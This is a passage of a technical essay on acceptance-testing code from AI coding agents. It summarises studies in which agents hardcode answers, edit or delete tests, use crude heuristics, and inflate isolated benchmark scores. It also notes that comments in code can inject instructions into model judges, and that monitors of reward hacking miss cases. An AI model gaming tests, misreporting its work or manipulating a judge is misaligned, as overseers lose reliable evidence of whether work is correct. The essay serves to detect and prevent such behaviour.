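The reserve is most useful if it differs in kind from the main search. If the search uses random lists, the reserve could contain requests from real users, or inputs written by a language model that has read the specification. Once someone reveals a reserve test, it becomes a visible test and the team has to write a replacement.

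Even if the acceptance test reports only "failed", the agent can try again, and each attempt raises the chance of accepting a wrong candidate, just as each additional candidate does when a team chooses among many. Before the first submission, the team should therefore set a limit on attempts and reserve enough tests for all of them.

A limit on attempts also saves effort. Luu notes that asking an agent to keep revising a program often works worse than having it start again, and Meta saw more shortcuts when it asked a model to retry in the same conversation. A new agent starting from scratch shouldn't receive the old agent's code, which might contain the old agent's misunderstanding.

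### Which counterexample to return

*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies how well models repair code after a property fails. Its system, Property-Generated Solver, divides the work between a generator that writes the program and a tester that writes up to five properties and a script that produces 20 inputs. After a failure, the generator receives the input, the wrong output and a description of the property that the program broke. It has at most five rounds to repair the program.

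The division is meant to prevent what the paper calls a "cycle of self-deception", in which the tests repeat the program's mistake. For example, a model asked for the prime factors of 12 might write code that returns [2,3], omitting the second 2, and then write a test that expects [2,3]. Checking the property that the factors multiply to 12 exposes the mistake without anyone stating the right answer.

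The table shows the share of initially wrong programs that each method repaired well enough to pass the hidden tests of two benchmarks:

| Model | HumanEval, best other method | HumanEval, Property-Generated Solver | MBPP, best other method | MBPP, Property-Generated Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 43.7% | 53.8% | 16.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 40.0% | 55.0% | 12.3% | 25.1% |
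| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | 45.5% | 63.6% | 29.3% | 48.1% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few programs. DeepSeek-R1 initially got only 11 HumanEval problems wrong, so its improvement from 45.5% to 63.6% is the difference between repairing five and seven. On LiveCodeBench, a larger set of harder problems, the model's final score was 74.5% with Property-Generated Solver, only two percentage points above its 72.5% with the best other method.

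One comparison covers only the LiveCodeBench problems that the model failed at first but could solve with feedback from some set of tests. Feedback from the public tests repaired 46.6% of these programs, and adding feedback from properties raised this to 75.9%. The comparison leaves out every program that no feedback could fix, so it overstates how often feedback will fix a rejected program.

He and colleagues also varied which failing input the generator received. The final score was 74.5% with the shortest input, 72.1% with one of median length and 71.5% with the longest. Choosing inputs that ran the most code, a common aim in testing, did no better than choosing those of median length. The differences are small, but short inputs also used fewer tokens, which is another reason to shrink a counterexample before returning it.

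The system doesn't separate testing from code generation enough to serve as an acceptance test. The tester's prompt includes the candidate's code, which can lead a model to copy the code's mistakes, and the generator inserts the property checks into its own program and runs them. That is acceptable during development, but a team making the final decision should keep both writing and running the checks away from the agent. He et al. did so in effect when they measured their results on hidden tests that played no part in the repairs.

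### Letting the agent report a bad test

The tester sometimes rejects a correct program. If the agent has no way to object, it can pass only by breaking its program or cheating.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a way to report such defects. The experiment used nine programming-contest problems from the benchmark EvilGenie, each with wrong test data or a checker that rejected some correct solutions. Eight models attempted each problem five times in every condition, for 360 runs per condition. Some agents had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, some had a written policy against hardcoding answers and editing tests, and some had both. The table shows how often agents did what the policy prohibits:

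| What the agent had | Runs with a hardcoded answer or edited test |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. The share of problems solved hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither to 52.5% with both. Agents filed 154 reports and correctly identified the defect in 153 of them.

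In the study, editing a test file counts as cheating even when the agent also submits a correct solution, as it did in 70 of the 193 cheating runs across the four main conditions. An acceptance procedure should still prohibit such edits, since a team can't rely on a test that the agent has changed.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the tool itself, because Gomez notes that the prompts for agents with the tool also told them that reporting is "always preferable to gaming the tests". All the results come from nine problems, with rates of cheating without any intervention that ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

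The accuracy of the reports is harder to apply to acceptance testing because every problem on which agents could file a report had a defect. The study therefore can't show how often an agent would blame a correct test, which an agent has a reason to do when its work keeps failing. A team can measure how often this happens by including tasks with correct tests and counting the false reports.

An agent's report of a faulty test should therefore start a review, but the rejection should stand in the meantime. The agent should name the requirement it thinks the test contradicts, and someone else should check that claim against the specification. If the test is wrong, the tester corrects it and reruns it on every candidate it had rejected, including those whose agents didn't complain. If the specification is unclear, whoever requested the work decides what it should say, and the agent gets another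 attempt that doesn't count toward the limit.

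## Faults and shortcuts that the search misses

Hiding the acceptance test from an agent stops it from writing code to fit that test. Some faulty programs would still pass, either because the search never produces an input that triggers the fault or because no oracle checks the result. The table groups these programs by what would expose them. The remedies are the same whether the agent took a shortcut or made an honest mistake.

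| Fault or shortcut | Sign that betrays it | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to known tests | Values from the visible tests in the code, or code that reads the test files | New inputs in every round |
| Features that work only separately | Separate code for each feature, with no shared data | A generator that combines features |
| Failure under a rare condition | Fixed limits, unusual constants, or special treatment of large inputs | A reader who chooses inputs for that code |
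| Breach of a requirement that no oracle checks | A sentence in the specification with no matching check | Writing the missing check, or inspecting the work |

A program that contains only the answers to the five interval tests would fail on almost any other list. An agent can also write a real algorithm and add stored answers for the tests that the algorithm fails. New inputs then test the algorithm itself.

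The second row includes the database programs in SpecBench that couldn't join, group and filter in one query. A program with ten features has 120 possible sets of three, too many for anyone to test by hand. A generator that uses each feature in a tenth of its inputs produces a particular set of three once in a thousand inputs. If it uses each feature half the time, one input in eight contains all three. To trigger a fault, the features also have to act on the same data, as in the libxslt bug, which appeared only when one function's result became another's input.

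Candidate B is an example of the third row. Random inputs expose its fault only by luck, unless the generator favors extreme values. A coverage report doesn't help here, because it points to code that no input has run, and candidate B's faulty line runs on every list of two or more intervals. Someone has to read the line and think about what happens with the largest integer. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it, so a clean result may not hold in real use.

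More searching does not help with the last row. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an early case involving GenProg, a program that repairs other programs automatically. GenProg had to produce a working sorting program, but it produced one that always returned an empty list. The checker tested only whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as ordered, so the program would have passed on every possible input.

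### Three ways to detect shortcuts

The experiment on reporting bad tests used the EvilGenie benchmark. In the EvilGenie study itself, Gabor and colleagues examined how to detect shortcuts. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents had ten minutes per problem and could read, run and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

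They then compared three detectors. The first flagged any program that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. The second flagged changes to the test files. The third was a language model that read the problem and the finished program, then labeled the program a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a method that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. One of Claude Code's programs tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones.

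Nine of the problems had faulty tests. On the other 145, the detectors did as follows:

| Detector | What it caught | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 5 programs with shortcuts | Flagged 4 legitimate attempts and missed 3 heuristics |
| Changes to test files | 6 changes or deletions, all by Gemini | None of the 6 programs was wrong |
| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude Code only) | Every confirmed reward hack | Flagged 1 legitimate program |

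The held-out tests missed the three heuristics because they came from the same collection as the visible tests and had the same gaps. If 0 is the right answer to nearly every large test in the collection, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will probably pass both sets. The judge read the code instead of relying on the tests, so it could see the line that returned 0, however rarely that line gave a wrong answer.

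The held-out tests' false alarms matter less for acceptance than their failure to catch the three heuristics, because a team relying on those tests would have accepted wrong programs. Three of the four flagged programs were too slow and one missed an edge case, so a team would have been right to reject them all. The tests were poor at telling cheating from honest mistakes, but an acceptance test doesn't need to do that.

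Edit detection, by contrast, flagged harmless changes. In five of the six cases, Gemini had deleted the test files after its program passed, apparently as routine cleanup. In the sixth, it changed the test script, but its program also passed the original version. A team that keeps its own copy of the tests can still run them after an agent deletes the visible ones.

The judge's nearly perfect record calls for some caution because the dataset contained only 12 confirmed reward hacks, including those on the faulty problems. People mainly reviewed programs that a detector had flagged, so a shortcut that fooled every detector would not appear in the results. On the nine faulty problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Both misses involved a test that expected "3 0" for the input 27, although the problem asked for positive integers. An agent had added special code to pass this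 incorrect test. The judge couldn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake.

Contest programs are also short. Gabor and colleagues note that in another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, model judges were much less reliable on real codebases than on contest problems. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of reward hack, of which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%.

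### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

A test can accurately measure the wrong thing. The appendix of the SpecBench paper contains an earlier study with 43 tasks in which agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. While working, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete machine-learning model and measured how fast that model trained.

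In 73.8% of the optimizations, the kernel became faster in isolation but training did not. According to Zhao and colleagues, this can happen when an agent disables gradients (the quantities that a model learns from), writes a kernel that handles only a narrow range of array shapes, or changes the numerical precision of the whole program.

The 73.8% includes kernels for which the training run failed altogether. It may also include kernels that are faster without taking a shortcut but, like the shortcuts, do little to speed up training. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

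Longer runs made the problem worse. The success rate in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than in training after 10 steps of optimization, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps. The agents probably found most of the real improvements early, and the search then kept whatever raised the visible score.

The same study included ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. The agents saw their scores on a few instances, and the researchers graded them on the full set. On these problems, 46.8% of the optimizations improved only the visible score. More varied instances would expose this overfitting, whereas the only convincing test for the kernels is to train a model with them. The isolated benchmark is useful during development because it is quick, but it shouldn't decide acceptance.

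Zhao and colleagues also had the agents review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. Reviews after every apparent improvement lowered the rate of hacking on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on the other ten problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped with kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not, so some of the benefit may be due to chance. Self-review can at best improve submissions and can't replace the training run.

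### Qualities that input and output do not show

A search gives the same verdict on two programs that behave identically on every input, even if one is 20 clear lines and the other is 400 lines with the same loop copied into five places. The second program will be harder to change later.

Maintainers consider qualities such as style when they decide whether to merge a patch. Poor style was one reason the maintainers in METR's study rejected AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

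Side effects are easier to test than style. Suppose a program returns the correct intervals but also saves every list it receives to a temporary file. An oracle that checks only the intervals will accept it, although the lists may be private and the files will eventually fill the disk. The tester can run the program in a sandbox that records which files it writes, which network connections it opens and which other programs it starts. Any recorded action that the task doesn't call for is a reason to investigate.

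Some security faults can be detected only after someone states the rule they break. A sanitizer can detect a memory error without such a rule, but a booking site that shows one customer another customer's reservations appears to be working normally. Once someone states that customers may see only their own reservations, a generator can create two customers and have each try to read the other's data.

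Language models can help find such logic bugs when nobody has written the rule down. Anthropic compared four ways of using them for this and found that the simplest methods worked best, so a team can try a simple method before building anything elaborate.

### Misreadings that the agent and the tester share

Suppose the agent and the tester both overlook the word "shortest" in the interval specification and assume that only overlapping intervals should merge. The agent's program returns [1,3] and [4,6] separately, and the tester's oracle gives the same answer, so the program passes however long the search runs. A correct program would merge the two intervals and therefore fail the first test that contains an adjacent pair.

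A tester can misread the specification in the same way as the agent, so its tests miss the error. Using a different model as the tester reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models often make the same mistakes. It helps more to have two readers, people or models, separately work out the expected results for a few inputs, using only the specification. The inputs should be ones on which two plausible readings give different answers. For example, a specification for merging intervals may not make clear whether [1,3] and [4,6] should be merged. If the readers disagree, the person who requested the work can settle the question before any code exists. Overlapping intervals such as [1,3] and [2,6] wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because both readings give [1,6].

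A test may be wrong if nobody can trace its expected result to a sentence in the specification. It may also be wrong if independent candidates all fail it, although those candidates may instead share a fault.

If both readers make the same mistake, only the requester or a user is likely to notice. The requester can also be wrong. Suppose the intervals are hotel stays, numbered by night, and the hotel wants a list of separate bookings. If one guest stays for nights 1 to 3 and another for nights 4 to 6, a program that follows the specification will merge them into one stay. Testing against the specification can't reveal that the hotel asked for the wrong thing, but a short trial with real bookings probably would.

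### Reading the code

Reading the code can catch stored answers, crude heuristics, poor structure and unwanted side effects, including some that the tests don't check for. People can't read code as fast as agents produce it, so it makes sense to have them read only the candidates that have survived the search, and to point them to the parts that show the signs listed in the first table.

Models can read everything, but their warnings need checking. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs involved reward hacking. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of the cases and had a false alarm rate of 4.6%. At those rates, it would flag about 15 of the reward hacks and about 35 honest runs, so a team that rejected every flagged run would reject more than twice as many honest runs as reward hacks.

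It is better to use a warning to choose test inputs. If the judge reports that a program returns 0 for every large input, the tester can run the program on inputs just above the cutoff, which are small enough for a slow but simple program to compute the right answer. One wrong result confirms the fault and gives the agent a specific failure to fix. If the tester can't find a failing input, a person should read the suspicious code and decide.

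Model judges can also be misled by text in the candidate's code, a weakness that ordinary tests largely avoid. A comment can give the judge instructions or claim that someone has already approved the method. Removing comments before the judge reads the code would block the simplest version of this attack, but variable names and messages can also contain such text.

### Formal proof

Reading and searching can both overlook a fault, but a valid proof rules out every fault that would make the proved statement false. Proofs used to be too expensive for almost everyone (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), but language models are changing that.

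In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, the alternative to fuzzing mentioned earlier. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, so they already had harnesses. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a statement about every input, and Claude wrote a proof of it. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, then verified each step. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs smaller than 64 MB. The work took a few weeks.

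The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed while it was working on formal proofs of existing software. One was a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines.

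People don't have to read a model's proof to trust it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

People do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. The specification requires

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

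while a proof establishes something of the form

∀x ∈ X: pre′(x) ⇒ Q(x, f′(x)).

Here pre′ defines the inputs the proof covers, Q is the property it establishes, and f′ is a mathematical model of the program. The second statement guarantees the first only if pre′ includes every valid input, Q is at least as strong as P, and the real program behaves like its model.

In Anthropic's proofs, pre′ excludes inputs of 64 MB or more. The model f′ is a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a simulated RISC-V processor and a simplified version of Linux. Q is the condition that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. As EconoTimes notes, the proofs don't establish that the libraries have no other bugs.

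When Q comes from a test harness, a proof covers only what the harness checks, and the interval task shows how much that can leave open. The first C++ harness for that task only called `merge(xs)`, so the corresponding theorem would be that merging never crashes. Candidate A never crashes, so a valid proof could exist for it even though it returns [1,3] when given [1,10], [2,3]. A valid proof could also exist for candidate B if the compiled sum wraps around instead of crashing. The second harness stopped the program whenever `accept` found a wrong answer, so its theorem would be that every answer is right. That theorem would be false for both candidates, so no proof of it could exist for either.

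A theorem can also cover only part of a program's correct behavior, for example that its output is sorted and its intervals don't overlap. Some proofs do cover what a program is supposed to compute. In the same project, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, RFC 1950. This was possible because a detailed standard already existed, but the tasks people give to agents rarely have one.

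In September 2026, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team described how he had used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of an existing codebase, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Several specialists then pointed out limits of formal methods. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but note that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, and that some properties can't be expressed in TLA+, one of the languages used in the experiment. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but gains little confidence from hearing that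 a system is "formally verified", because people mean very different things by it.

The statement being proved can also be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor works. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could leave a real weakness that the proof doesn't cover.

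For an agent's everyday work, a proof is most worthwhile when a small piece of code has a precise specification and a failure would be serious. It can replace much of the search for rare inputs, since it covers all of them. It can't correct a misreading of the task, and it doesn't make the code easier to maintain. A formal model can be useful even without a finished proof. Tolmach and Klaus suggest that it can serve as a reference for fuzzing.

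A team can also test the proposed theorem before anyone tries to prove it. For the interval task, the team could check whether the theorem allows 1,3 as the output for [[1,10], [2,3]], and whether it allows an empty list as the output for a non-empty input. If either is allowed, the team should strengthen the theorem.
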